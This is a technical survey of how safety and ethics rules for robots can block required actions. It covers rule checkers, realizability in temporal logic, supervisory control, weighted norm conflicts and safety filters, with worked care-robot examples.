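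In fact, none of the eight purposes could have failed against the original AutoCar rules. Those rules forbid only two actions, recording people without their consent and changing the current driving, and no purpose or other rule requires either. The remaining rules only demand actions, and nothing in the check prevents the car from performing them all at once. A trace in which the car drives, parks, stops and changes lanes at the same instant obeys every rule. For this rule set, then, a result of zero over-restrictions is not evidence that the rules leave the car able to do its job. (Feng and colleagues do write that checking the purposes helped AutoCar's writers correct some responses and set priorities between rules.)

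Another possible explanation is that over-restriction is rare. The study's design cannot separate this from weak purposes or the effect of the manual review, because nobody ran the checker before the review and the paper's tables do not give the number of purposes for each system. A better test would be to plant known blocks in a rule set and see whether purposes written by other people reveal them.

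### Facts missing from the rules

The impossible AutoCar trace passes because the checker treats every event and measure as a bare name. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with two rules:

- When the battery is low, mute notifications.
- When the battery is low, send the user a warning.

A reader can see from these rules that the warning will not get through if the robot mutes its notifications at the same moment. The checker finds no conflict because nothing in the logic connects `MuteNotifications` to `SendUserWarning`.

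This weakness can cause the check to miss over-restriction, but not to report it falsely. A fact such as "these two events cannot happen together" only removes traces, so a purpose that fails without such facts will still fail with them. However, a purpose that passes without them may do so only because of a trace that could never happen.

The care robot's consent rule shows how serious this could be. Suppose its writers had added a measure for whether the person is responsive, left the faulty rule unchanged, and tested whether the robot could call within four minutes for an unresponsive person. The rule set would have passed, because the checker could choose a case in which the person is unresponsive but still assents to the call. For the test to reveal the block, someone would also have to state that an unresponsive person cannot assent.

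### Asking a language model for the missing facts

The same paper proposes RAINCOAT, a method of asking a language model for these facts. The researchers gave GPT-4 the names of a system's events and measures and asked about possible relations, such as whether one event always comes before another or whether two measures can never both be true. They had the model justify each answer before giving it, because this seemed to make it less likely to answer at random and then invent a reason.

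A program then looks for contradictions among the answers. Suppose the model has answered that event A always involves event B, and that B cannot happen at the same time as C. Then A cannot happen at the same time as C either. If the model did not list this relation, the program queries the model about it. If the new answer is yes but the model has also answered that A always involves C, the program drops one of the answers. The remaining answers are consistent but may still be wrong, so the people who wrote the rules review them.

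For the nine systems, RAINCOAT suggested 103 relations, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 53 of them. Accuracy varied a lot between systems. Reviewers confirmed 15 of 20 relations for DAISY but only one of nine for SafeSCAD. Reviewing each system took 4 to 30 minutes. Current models would very likely make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but some relations depend on how a particular robot works, which the names alone don't show.

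With the confirmed relations added, the checker found 13 new faults, all of which the writers considered relevant. Six were rules that clashed with others every time they applied, five of them in DAISY, and seven were redundant rules. None was an over-restriction. This is some evidence that missing facts had not caused the checker to overlook many over-restrictions, but only for the purposes the writers had already written down.

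RAINCOAT's automatic search also covers only relations between two events or between two measures. "Muting contradicts warning" means the two cannot happen at the same instant, so a robot that mutes its notifications and sends the warning a second later passes the check, even though the user still misses the warning. To catch this, people have to add by hand that muting lasts until the robot turns notifications back on and that no warning gets through in the meantime. The extended rule language can express both facts.

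### Why conflicts come first

RAINCOAT checks for conflicts first because they can distort the later checks. Suppose one rule requires a robot to do B whenever A happens, and another forbids B for 10 minutes after A. Any purpose that begins with A then fails, so the writers may look for a rule that is too strict when the real problem is the contradiction. Any harmful behaviour that begins with A also appears impossible, so an insufficiency stays hidden.

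The checker looks for redundant rules last, partly because they do the least harm and partly because a conflict can make a useful rule look redundant. If nothing can happen after A without breaking a rule, any further rule about A seems to add nothing.

In a second experiment, two pairs of people used the full method to write new rules. A philosopher and a psychologist worked on Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia at home. A lawyer and a doctor worked on Tabiat, a phone app that tracks symptoms of lung disease. Both pairs removed every fault the checker could find in at most three rounds of repair, and neither pair needed any rounds for over-restriction.

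These rules were new and had not been manually reviewed before, so the experiment suggests that manual review is not the main reason over-restriction is rare. But the experiment covers only two rule sets, and the people who wrote the rules were again co-authors.

Manual review was not very reliable. The lawyer and the doctor had earlier written 57 rules for Casper with guidance on what to cover but without a checker. A later check found 24 conflicts and 12 redundant rules that their review had missed. Nobody tested those rules for over-restriction, which the two writers later regretted.

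### What the usability trial left out

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, four practitioners tried an improved version of the tool, with new diagnoses, on conflicts and insufficiencies. Their average time to understand and resolve a fault fell by about 40% for conflicts and by about half for insufficiencies. Some of this improvement came from a new auto-complete feature rather than from better explanations.

The new version also lists existing rules that mention the same events as the harmful behaviour. This helped with BSN, where it listed three rules, but less with ASPEN, where it listed nine and the practitioners had to read almost the whole rule set.

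The trial did not time anyone repairing an over-restriction, although SafeSCAD was one of its four systems. The evidence that people can easily understand and fix this kind of fault therefore comes from the two cases in the original study, where the people who built the checker were present.

### How the writers repaired their rules

Feng and colleagues report that the writers added a rule in 60% of their repairs, refined one in 23%, removed one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. These percentages count changes to rules, not faults resolved, and 52 of the 87 changes were additions. AutoCar accounts for 20 of the 52. Twelve of its new rules are nearly identical, each stopping the car from recording people without consent on a different occasion, such as when it changes speed or lanes. Every SLEEC rule needs a trigger, which is presumably why the writers repeated the ban instead of stating it once.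 Without AutoCar, additions make up about half of the changes.

Insufficiency was the most common fault, and adding a rule is a natural way to fix it. Adding a rule can never fix an over-restriction, because each new rule shrinks the set of permitted traces or leaves it unchanged, and it can also block another purpose. A team that resolves dozens of insufficiencies by adding bans should therefore retest every purpose, including those that passed the first time.

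AutoCar shows how one repair can lead to another. The writers worried that the car might turn off its sensors just as the user turned the system on, so they added a rule against it. The new rule caused a conflict, so they limited it to cases where the user had not turned the system off. According to comments in the published rules, three of AutoCar's four conflict repairs changed a rule that was itself a repair.

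### Newer approaches to repair

The rule writers in the nine-system study wanted the tool to suggest repairs as well as find faults. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* uses a language model to explain conflicts and explore ways to resolve them. In its example, one of the conflicting rules forbids an emergency call for two minutes when the emergency level is below a threshold.

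It is easy to remove a conflict badly. A model could resolve this one by deleting the rule that requires the call, but the ban would remain, and the robot would be unable to call for help within the first two minutes. Someone should run each suggested repair through the checker with all the purposes, however sensible the explanation sounds.

A robot could also settle a conflict by asking the person concerned. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* cites a 2025 paper by Townsend and colleagues on resolving conflicts through interaction between people and autonomous systems. Asking seems a good solution for curtains, since the user knows best whether privacy or daylight matters more to them. But some people cannot answer, so a rule set that relies on asking still needs a default for when no answer comes.

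*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* itself proposes replacing some yes-or-no conditions with degrees. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, had translated the curtain rule into ordinary logic, in which the user either is or is not highly distressed. The newer paper calculates a distress score from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Rules assign low, medium or high distress to combinations of readings, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ according to how well the readings fit it, and the score is the weighted average of the values *D*ᵢ:

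*D*\* = Σ *D*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the paper's example, the score is 0.635, above the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

The threshold needs more justification than the paper gives. This formula could produce a score of 0.635 when rules for medium distress carry 55% of the weight and rules for high distress carry 45%. The robot would then override the user's privacy even though the readings fit medium distress better. The paper works through only this one case and does not test the method with users.

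Scoring distress by degree doesn't rule out over-restriction. It moves the line between permitted and forbidden actions, but the robot must still either act or not act. A user who scores 0.59 gets the same closed curtains as one who is calm. A distress score also might not help an unconscious person on the floor, because the only rule the paper spells out links high pulse and blood pressure readings to high distress, and someone who has passed out may have normal or low readings.

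## Robot tasks that no strategy can guarantee

A rule set passes the check for over-restriction if at least one permitted trace contains the required action, even if that trace depends on what someone other than the robot does. Suppose a care-home robot must deliver a resident's medicine once it is due but must never enter her room while she is undressed. If she gets dressed 10 minutes after the dose falls due, the robot can deliver it without breaking the privacy rule. The requirements are therefore *satisfiable*, which means that at least one possible course of events meets them. But she might stay undressed all day, and then the robot cannot meet both requirements. They are therefore not *realizable*, because the robot has no strategy that meets them for everything the resident might do.

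A task is realizable if some strategy achieves it however events unfold, without knowing the future. Suppose the robot had to knock exactly one minute before the resident finished dressing. There would always be a right time to knock, but the robot would learn it only afterwards, so no strategy could guarantee a knock at the right time.

*Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2013) points out that people who specify robot tasks often do not know in advance whether a task is feasible. Software can check this for tasks written in a suitable logic.

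### The medicine task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes what is true at each moment in an endless sequence. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- □*p* ("always *p*") means that *p* is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇*p* ("eventually *p*") means that *p* is true now or at some later moment.
- □◇*p* means that *p* is true again and again, without end.

Let each moment be one minute. The robot can observe whether a dose has just fallen due (`due`) and whether the resident is undressed (`undressed`). It controls `deliver`, which here means entering the room and handing over the medicine, all within a minute. With → for "if... then" and ¬ for "not", the two requirements are:

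- **Privacy:** □(`undressed` → ¬`deliver`)
- **Delivery:** □(`due` → ◇`deliver`)

The delivery requirement has no deadline. Adding a 30-minute deadline gives □(`due` → ◇≤30 `deliver`), where ◇≤30 means "now or within the next 30 minutes".

### A game against the resident

*Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) defines realizability much like a game between the robot and its environment, which is everything the robot does not control. At each moment the environment moves first. In the example, it settles whether a dose is due and whether the resident is undressed. The robot sees this and decides whether to deliver. The robot wins if the whole endless sequence of moves meets the requirements. The resident is treated as an opponent to cover everything she might do, not because she is assumed to be trying to thwart the robot.

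If the robot has no winning strategy, software can compute a winning strategy for the environment, called a *counterstrategy*. Here, the counterstrategy is for the resident to stay undressed forever once a dose falls due. The robot can then either wait forever, which breaks the delivery requirement, or go in, which breaks the privacy rule.

The counterstrategy also serves as a diagnosis because it describes the situation the designers have not provided for. This one is easy to follow because the resident does the same thing whatever the robot does. Other counterstrategies depend on the robot's moves. If a resident undressed only when the robot came to the door, for example, the designers would have to follow a branching set of moves and replies.

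### What an assumption can rescue

One possible repair is to assume that the resident is dressed again and again, or □◇¬`undressed`. The robot then has to meet its requirements only if the assumption holds:

□◇¬`undressed` → (privacy and delivery)

The robot can now win by waiting at the door and delivering the medicine in the first minute that the resident is dressed. The assumption guarantees that such a minute will come, but it could be next week.

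Even under the same assumption, the robot cannot guarantee that it will meet the 30-minute deadline. The resident can stay undressed from minute 0 to minute 30 and get dressed at minute 31. If she keeps doing this, she is dressed again and again, but the medicine is late every time.

| Required action | Assumption about the resident | Can the robot guarantee it? | Winning play |
|---|---|---|---|
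| Deliver eventually | None | No | The resident stays undressed forever |
| Deliver eventually | She is dressed again and again | Yes | The robot waits and delivers when she is dressed |
| Deliver within 30 minutes | She is dressed again and again | No | She gets dressed at minute 31 |
| Deliver within 30 minutes | She is dressed at some point in the 30 minutes after a dose falls due | Yes | The robot waits and delivers when she is dressed |
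| Deliver or alert a carer within 30 minutes | None | Yes | The robot alerts a carer at minute 30 if it has not delivered |

Assumptions need care because an "if... then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. If the resident never gets dressed again, a robot that does nothing about her medicine still satisfies the formula. A robot meant to help her dress could even satisfy it by not helping, since that would make the assumption false. So it seems safer to make assumptions only about things the robot cannot influence.

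Raman and Kress-Gazit cite earlier methods that calculate which extra assumptions would make a task realizable, one of them by analysing the counterstrategy. Such a method could show that the medicine task is realizable if the resident is always dressed within half an hour, but only people who know her can say whether that assumption is true.

The last row of the table changes the required action instead. It assumes that the alert gets through, but it needs no assumption about the resident's clothes. This is probably the best repair for important medicine, because somebody finds out about the missed dose in time.

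### Finding the guilty requirements

A real task has many more requirements, and most of them are unrelated to the failure. Raman and Kress-Gazit use the LTLMoP toolbox, which translates sentences in restricted English into LTL and then tries to build a controller that satisfies them. If no such controller exists, their method looks for a small set of sentences that cause the failure.

The specifications consist of starting conditions, safety rules and goals that the robot must reach again and again. A robot can fail in two ways. In a *deadlock*, it reaches a point where every possible move breaks a safety rule. In a *livelock*, it can keep moving forever without breaking a rule but can never reach one of its goals.

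In the livelock example, a robot starts at one end of a building and must reach a room at the other end. It must always keep its camera on, and it must not pass through a certain region while it senses a person. If its sensor keeps detecting a person, the robot can wander among the first four rooms indefinitely, and the medicine task fails in the same way.

The earlier method from 2013 would have identified the unreachable goal in this example but blamed all the safety rules together, including the harmless one about the camera. The 2014 method finds a *minimal core*, a set of requirements that is still impossible to guarantee but becomes possible if any one of them is removed. The most dependable way to find it is to leave out the safety rules one at a time and repeat the realizability check. Suppose the medicine robot also had to keep its lights on and stay quiet while the resident is on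 the phone:

1. Without the rule about lights, the robot still cannot guarantee delivery, so the software drops that rule for good.
2. Without the privacy rule, the robot can guarantee delivery, so the software puts that rule back.
3. Without the rule about phone calls, the robot still cannot guarantee delivery, so the software drops that rule too.

The privacy rule and the delivery goal are left. There may be other minimal cores, including smaller ones. If a second rule also blocked delivery by itself, the software would drop whichever of the two rules it tried removing first and report only the other. As with written rules, the designers need to rerun the check after each repair.

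Repeating the full check for every rule can be slow, so Raman and Kress-Gazit also use a shortcut. For a deadlock, they take the point in the counterstrategy where the robot gets stuck and write its next move as a statement in ordinary logic. A standard solver then finds the parts that contradict each other.

The shortcut is less reliable for a livelock because someone has to choose how many moves to write out. In the building example, with eight moves or fewer, the solver identifies only the floor plan as the cause, because the robot could not reach the far room that quickly even with nobody around. With nine moves, it identifies the rule about people as the cause. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the right number in general.

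### What users were told

The toolbox explains the problem by highlighting sentences in the user's specification. In one example, a robot that senses a person must stay there and radio for help, but it may be on the porch only if it is carrying a hazardous item. If it meets a person on the porch while carrying nothing, it must both stay and leave. A 2012 method by Raman and Kress-Gazit highlighted every starting condition and safety rule, while the 2014 method highlights only the few sentences that cause the deadlock.

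Users can also play the game themselves. One specification has two lines, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The user controls the robot, and the program moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program blocks the move and shows that it would break the second line. Someone who has never seen a temporal formula would probably understand the conflict more easily by losing this game than by reading a printed counterstrategy.

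*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that takes commands and explains failures in natural language, with examples involving a robot assistant in a hospital. *Unsynthesizable Cores* also draws its evidence from worked examples, which show that the explanations get shorter, but it doesn't measure whether people then make better repairs.

The method may lead to poor repairs because it takes the assumptions about the environment as given and looks for faults only in what the robot has to do. For the medicine task, it would highlight the privacy rule and the delivery goal but would not suggest alerting a carer, and a user in a hurry might delete the privacy rule.

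### A dressing robot checked with NASA's tool

Engineers can run a similar check with FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which translates restricted English into temporal logic. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used it in *Plenty to FRET About* on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The requirements came from an analysis of what could go wrong. The researchers split some and merged others, which left 117 distinct requirements.

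Writing the requirements in FRET meant settling details that the English had left open. One requirement was that the robot must take corrective action "in a timely manner". FRET can show that a number is missing but cannot supply the right one, so the new wording, "within 30 seconds", relied on an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. FRET then produced a formula containing `F[0,30]`, its notation for "now or within 30".

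Many of the failures in the realizability check occurred because the requirements did not adequately describe the robot's starting state. The checker could therefore start the robot in a situation that already broke them. Chakraborty and colleagues found this problem in four of their six categories of requirements. These failures do not mean that the rules were too strict. The check also ran out of time on several groups of requirements and crashed on one.

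The analysis found a real conflict between two requirements. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. The other required it to use more than one channel, such as speech and a screen, before confirming an incomplete spoken command. In FRET, "immediately" means at the same moment. If a user gives a spoken command that is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has to confirm it at once but also use more than one channel before confirming it.

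Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first requirement so that the robot must use several channels before it confirms. They repeated the check but do not report the result, so it is unclear whether the change removed every conflict.

The new wording may also create the opposite fault, letting the robot obey the requirement by never confirming an ambiguous command. The original wording required a confirmation. FRET translates a similar requirement, that the robot must dress the person correctly before the task counts as complete, into a formula that the robot satisfies if it never completes the task, and it may treat the new wording the same way. "Before" appears in 38 of the 117 requirements, so it would be worth checking whether the action in each one is also required somewhere.

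A more serious limitation for finding blocked actions is that the researchers checked each category separately. If a safety rule made a required message impossible, neither the safety check nor the communication check would have found the clash. The check also ignored probabilities, so it treated a requirement to do something with a probability above 0.9 as a requirement to always do it.

Medical-device engineers face similar problems. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes four projects, one of which used FRET to formalize the requirements for a mechanical lung ventilator in preparation for building a formal model of it. In an invented example, a ventilator must deliver a minimum volume of air each minute and never exceed a certain pressure. It can do both for most patients, so the requirements are satisfiable. But they are unrealizable, because no strategy achieves both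 if the breathing tube is blocked. A requirement to deliver the volume or sound an alarm would be realizable if the alarm works.

### Computing the least restrictive controller

The methods so far start with a task and look for a strategy. *Supervisory control theory*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, starts with everything a machine could physically do and removes as little as possible. Engineers describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The controller, called a *supervisor*, can disable controllable events such as "start the motor", but not uncontrollable ones such as "the sensor has detected the end of the track".

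Baeten, van de Mortel-Fronczak and Rooda (2016), in *Integration of Supervisory Control Synthesis in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, list five conditions for a supervisor:

1. The supervised machine obeys the rules.
2. The supervisor never disables an uncontrollable event.
3. It relies only on events it can observe.
4. The machine is *nonblocking*, which means that it can always still reach a state that the engineers have marked as finished.
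5. The supervisor is *maximally permissive*, which means that it disables nothing it does not have to.

The fourth and fifth conditions are attractive for robots that safety rules might prevent from acting. Baeten and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two factory machines and a vehicle. The vehicle can carry only one part at a time, either from the first machine to the second or from the second to a store.

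Without a supervisor, the system can jam. Suppose both machines are working and the vehicle collects a part from the first. The vehicle cannot unload because the second machine is busy, and the second machine cannot release its part because the vehicle is full. Once the first machine has started on another part, nothing can move.

The software works backwards from the jam. It cannot stop a machine from finishing or the vehicle from collecting the part, so it has to act earlier. It forbids the first machine from starting while the second is busy, and the vehicle from loading the second machine while the first is busy. But the second ban creates a new dead end, in which the vehicle is holding a part for the second machine and the first machine is already working. The software therefore also forbids the first machine from starting while the vehicle holds such a part, which ensures that the system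 can always finish.

A nonblocking system can always still finish its task, but it isn't guaranteed to. While the medicine robot waits outside the door, the resident might still get dressed, so the system is nonblocking even though the medicine might never arrive. Baeten and colleagues therefore say that engineers generally still have to check liveness.

*An Integrated Systems Engineering Framework for Supervisor Synthesis, Verification, and Performance Evaluation* (Markovski, 2013) adds that a supervisor may have to remove useful states because they inevitably lead to unsafe ones. Engineers usually discover this only while computing the supervisor or afterward. Such a removal means either that the rules are too strict or that the model of the machine is wrong or not detailed enough. Markovski proposes computing the supervisor first, then using a separate program to check that the machine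 can still do its job.

### The patient table of an MRI scanner

Researchers in Eindhoven applied supervisory control to the table that moves patients into a Philips MRI scanner. The table rises and falls, and its top slides in and out of the scanner's tunnel. The rules stop the table from moving past its end positions or hitting the magnet, and determine when the operator can move it by motor or by hand.

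Schiffelers, Theunissen and colleagues (2009), in *Model-Based Engineering of Supervisory Controllers using CIF*, built the model from 27 small descriptions of the equipment and 57 small descriptions of the rules. Software computed 14 supervisors that together enforce all the rules. Baeten and colleagues report a version with a single supervisor of 2,976 states. The researchers went beyond simulation and tested the controller on the physical table, as Theunissen, Petreczky and colleagues (2014) report in *Application of supervisory control synthesis to a patient support table*.

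In the original version, the table did nothing when the operator pushed the switch up if the table was below its highest position and its top was not fully out of the tunnel. Presumably the rules prevented it from rising there because it might hit the magnet. Users found this confusing, so the engineers added a requirement that the table first slide all the way out, then rise if the operator was still holding the switch up. Computing and producing the new supervisor took about four hours, compared with an estimated week under the existing process.

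The original behaviour satisfied all five conditions. The supervisor obeyed its rules and banned only what they forbade. The table was not stuck, because an operator could still raise it by sliding it out first. However, no condition required the table to respond usefully to "up", and this omission went unnoticed until users found it.

The guarantee that the table can always finish also depends on which states the engineers mark as finished. Schiffelers and colleagues show one part of the equipment model in detail, the vertical movement, and they mark every state in it. If they marked every state in the rest of the model too, the guarantee would be meaningless, because a table that never moved would count as finished.

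Schiffelers and colleagues also give an example of how engineers could confuse a fact with a rule. The table's end sensors change only while the motor is moving, which is a fact about the equipment. If the engineers had written it as a rule for the supervisor to enforce, the software would have returned an empty supervisor, because no supervisor can stop a sensor from changing. Similarly, "the resident is dressed when her medicine is due" may be a reasonable assumption in the medicine task, but a robot can't enforce it as a rule.

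The table also has a hardware release that does not depend on the supervisor. It disconnects the motor, even if the software would keep it connected, so that the operator can move the tabletop by hand. If the rules wrongly blocked the motor, staff could still get the patient out. A care robot could have a similar safeguard for its most important required actions, such as an emergency button wired separately from its decision software.

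### When every plan breaks some rule

Sometimes a robot has to act even though it cannot obey all its rules, and many planners are not built for this. *How to Raise a Robot* (Hemken, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a care-home robot that clears a resident's table without moving personal items. The rule is a precondition, so the planner can plan to move an object only if someone has marked it as non-personal.

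The example works partly because the goal requires the robot to remove the dishes and the newspaper but leave the diary on the table. If the goal had been an empty table, the planner would have found no plan, and it would not have shown whether the robot was forbidden to move the diary or physically unable to. If the planner then found a plan when run again without the privacy rule, that would show that the rule was responsible.

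A planner that deals with uncertainty might instead choose the plan with the best chance of obeying every rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, explain why this fails when the rules conflict. Every plan then has a zero chance of obeying them all, so all plans score the same. For example, if the resident is certain to stay undressed, waiting outside, walking in and throwing the medicine away all score zero.

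The measure can also go wrong when the chance of obeying every rule is slightly above zero. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of obeying every rule but otherwise injures someone, while another always breaks a minor rule about noise. The planner would choose the first plan because the second has no chance of obeying every rule.

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend rules temporarily. Each rule has a weight, which is added to the plan's penalty for every step during which the rule is suspended. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected penalty. In temporal logic, a single breach makes an "always" rule false forever. Suspension avoids this problem because the robot's record of the rule pauses during the suspension and then continues, so the robot still has a reason to obey the rule afterwards.

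The demonstration uses a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted rules. They are to keep the rooms clean (1), not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and not let people be injured (40,000). If someone who is talking is about to walk into a dangerous mess, then under these weights, interrupting to warn them is clearly the better choice.

The results depend on more than the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz also use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later costs count for less. Suppose the medicine robot pays 50 for entering while the resident is undressed and 1 for every minute that the dose is overdue, and she is certain to stay undressed. If it never enters, its total cost is:

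1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is 100, so the robot goes in immediately. With γ = 0.95, the penalty is only 20, so the robot never goes in. The weights on privacy and medicine are the same in both cases, so whether the resident gets her dose depends on the discount factor γ. Designers should therefore test what the robot does in each important conflict, because sensible-looking weights don't determine its behavior on their own.

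Another option is a strict ranking, in which the robot may not break a higher-ranked rule to avoid violating a lower one, however serious the lower violation would be. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest ranking rules first and using weights only among rules of equal rank. Strict ranks are easier to explain but can be harsh. If privacy ranks above giving medicine on time, the robot will stay outside however overdue the dose is. For a few critical actions, such as emergency calls, it seems better for people to write and review an exception in advance than to leave the decision to a calculation.

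### Limits of size and of the model

All these methods get slower as the model grows. For the kind of specification that Raman and Kress-Gazit use, the time for one realizability check grows at worst in proportion to

(*m* × *n* × Σ)³

where *m* is the number of goals for the environment, *n* is the number for the robot, and Σ is the number of possible combinations of all the yes-or-no variables. Each new variable doubles Σ, which makes the worst case eight times slower. Deadlines are expensive for this reason. A counter for the 30-minute limit needs 32 values, one for each minute from 0 to 30 and one for when no dose is waiting. That takes five extra variables and makes the worst case about 33,000 times slower.

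Running times in practice are often far below the worst case. Most of the solver runs in *Unsynthesizable Cores* took less than a millisecond, although one variant of the kitchen example needed about a minute per run. But the time-outs on the dressing robot's requirements show that size is still a practical problem in 2026. Size also limits supervisory control. Baeten and colleagues had to divide the control of a theme-park vehicle into five smaller problems to use one method, and Markovski reports that methods which build liveness into the calculation could handle only about 1,000 to 100,000 states.

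A faster computer would not correct a wrong model. If the model leaves out the possibility that a resident locks the door, the software can prove that the robot will always deliver her medicine even though the robot can fail. Baeten and colleagues say that engineers lacked good tools for checking their models, and that the simulations they used instead took too much time. Hemken and colleagues doubt that people can describe every object, action and rule in a care home by hand.

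Models also commonly simplify timing. In the simulation of the MRI table, the supervisor and the equipment reacted to each event together. On the real table, Schiffelers and colleagues had to allow for delays in reading the sensors, sending messages and calculating the next command. The medicine example also simplifies timing by treating entry as a single step. In reality, the robot takes several seconds to cross the room, and the resident may start to undress when it is halfway to the bed. The yes-or-no variables leave out the robot's speed and the space around it, which determine whether it can then stop or turn round without hitting anything.

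## A safety filter that leaves no permitted motion

A *safety filter* usually enforces limits on distance and speed. It is software that sits between the planner and the motors and changes or blocks any motion command that would break a safety limit. Many times a second, it takes the planner's command and passes on either that command or the nearest permitted one.

Many filters use *control barrier functions*. A control barrier function, *h*(*x*), measures how much room is left in situation *x* before the robot breaks a limit. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a resident, *h* can be the distance between them minus 0.5 m. It is positive while the robot is far enough away, zero at the limit and negative if the robot is too close.

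The filter acts before *h* reaches zero. It requires

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but no faster than α times its current size. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 0.2 m may shrink at up to 0.2 m/s, and a margin of 0.1 m at up to 0.1 m/s. If the robot always uses the full allowance, a margin of 0.2 m falls to about 0.07 m after one second and never quite reaches zero.

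There is one such condition for each limit. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give the usual way of combining them. If *u*_des is the planner's command, the filter chooses the command *u* that solves:

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*_des‖², subject to *ḣ*ᵢ ≥ −αᵢ*h*ᵢ for every limit *i*, and *u* within what the motors can do

If the planner's command already meets every condition, the filter leaves it alone.

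A robot with a safety filter can fail to act because no command meets all the conditions, because the permitted commands make no progress toward the goal, or because a limit rules out the task. Only the first case produces a software error. In the other two, the filter appears to be working correctly.

### Between a resident and a wall

Suppose a robot stands 0.7 m from a resident on one side and 0.5 m from a wall on the other. It must stay at least 0.5 m from the resident and 0.3 m from the wall, so both margins are 0.2 m. Let *u* be the robot's speed away from the resident and *w* the resident's speed towards the robot, and let α = 1 per second.

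- **Resident:** the margin changes at *u* − *w*, so *u* − *w* ≥ −0.2, which means *u* ≥ *w* − 0.2.
- **Wall:** the margin changes at −*u*, so −*u* ≥ −0.2, which means *u* ≤ 0.2.

| Resident's approach speed (m/s) | Lowest *u* under the resident limit | Highest *u* under the wall limit | Permitted speeds away from the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
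| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 only |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |

If the planner commands the robot to stand still and the resident approaches at 0.3 m/s, the filter backs the robot away at 0.1 m/s. If the resident approaches at 0.6 m/s, the filter permits nothing, not even standing still, although both margins are positive and the robot could obey either limit alone.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls the effect of a moving obstacle "virtual drift" because the safety margin changes even if the robot does nothing. Safety depends on how fast the obstacle can move and whether the robot can get away quickly enough.

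In the 0.3 m/s case, the filter permits some speeds at first, but they run out after a third of a second if the resident keeps walking. When the robot backs away, it adds to one margin exactly what it takes from the other, so the sum of the margins depends only on the resident's movement. A permitted speed exists only while that sum is at least *w*/α, and the sum starts at 0.4 m and shrinks by 0.3 m every second. Engineers call the guarantee that a filter will continue to have a solution at every later moment *recursive feasibility*, and Kim writes that they frequently neglect it.

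Raising α to 2 per second permits the robot to move at 0.2 to 0.4 m/s when the resident approaches at 0.6 m/s, but only for about 0.17 seconds. No value of α can help for long, because the two limits take up 0.8 m of the 1.2 m of free space. Once the resident has walked 0.4 m, the robot cannot stand anywhere without breaking a limit.

When no command is permitted, the filter's output is undefined, so someone has to decide in advance what the robot will do. If it stops, the resident comes within 0.5 m of it after a third of a second. That is probably acceptable, because standing still is usually less dangerous than reversing quickly towards a wall.

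The engineers could also rewrite the resident limit so that it counts only the robot's own approach. The condition would become *u* ≥ −0.2, which always permits standing still, but the robot would no longer back away from someone who hasn't seen it.

### Robots that cannot stop at once

The robot in the example can change speed instantly, but a real one has momentum. According to Kim, a robot moving straight towards a wall at speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*, needs at least *v*²/(2*a*) of free space to stop. At 1 m/s with braking of 0.5 m/s², that is 1 m. If *h* measures only distance, a robot 0.8 m from the wall at that speed still has a positive margin, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

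For such robots, engineers use conditions on acceleration instead of speed, and choosing α becomes harder. A large α lets the robot approach quickly and brake late, which may require more braking than the motors can supply. A small α slows the robot even when it is far from obstacles, and may keep it from approaching them even when that is safe.

Kim simulated a robot with momentum among 10 round obstacles, running 100 trials for each setting. With α at 1 or 2, the robot never collided and the filter always found a permitted command, even with a speed limit of 5 m/s. With α at 5 and a speed limit of 3 m/s, the robot collided in 82% of trials, but the filter ran out of permitted commands in only 2%, so that failure is not a dependable warning of a collision. Robots modelled without momentum in the same study did not collide at any setting, so a demonstration on such a model is weak evidence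 of how a heavy care robot would behave.

A cautious α can also block motion at the planning stage. Some planners use the filter's condition to discard unsafe routes. Kim notes that such a planner may report no solution even when a collision-free path exists.

### Checking several limits in advance

Limits are *compatible* in a given situation if a single command satisfies all of them. In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) test this by multiplying each limit's condition by a weight of zero or more and adding the results, with the weights chosen so that the command cancels out. If any such weights leave a negative total, no command satisfies all the limits.

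In the example, the two conditions are *u* − *w* + 0.2 ≥ 0 and 0.2 − *u* ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels *u* and leaves 0.4 − *w* ≥ 0. The limits are therefore incompatible whenever the resident walks faster than 0.4 m/s.

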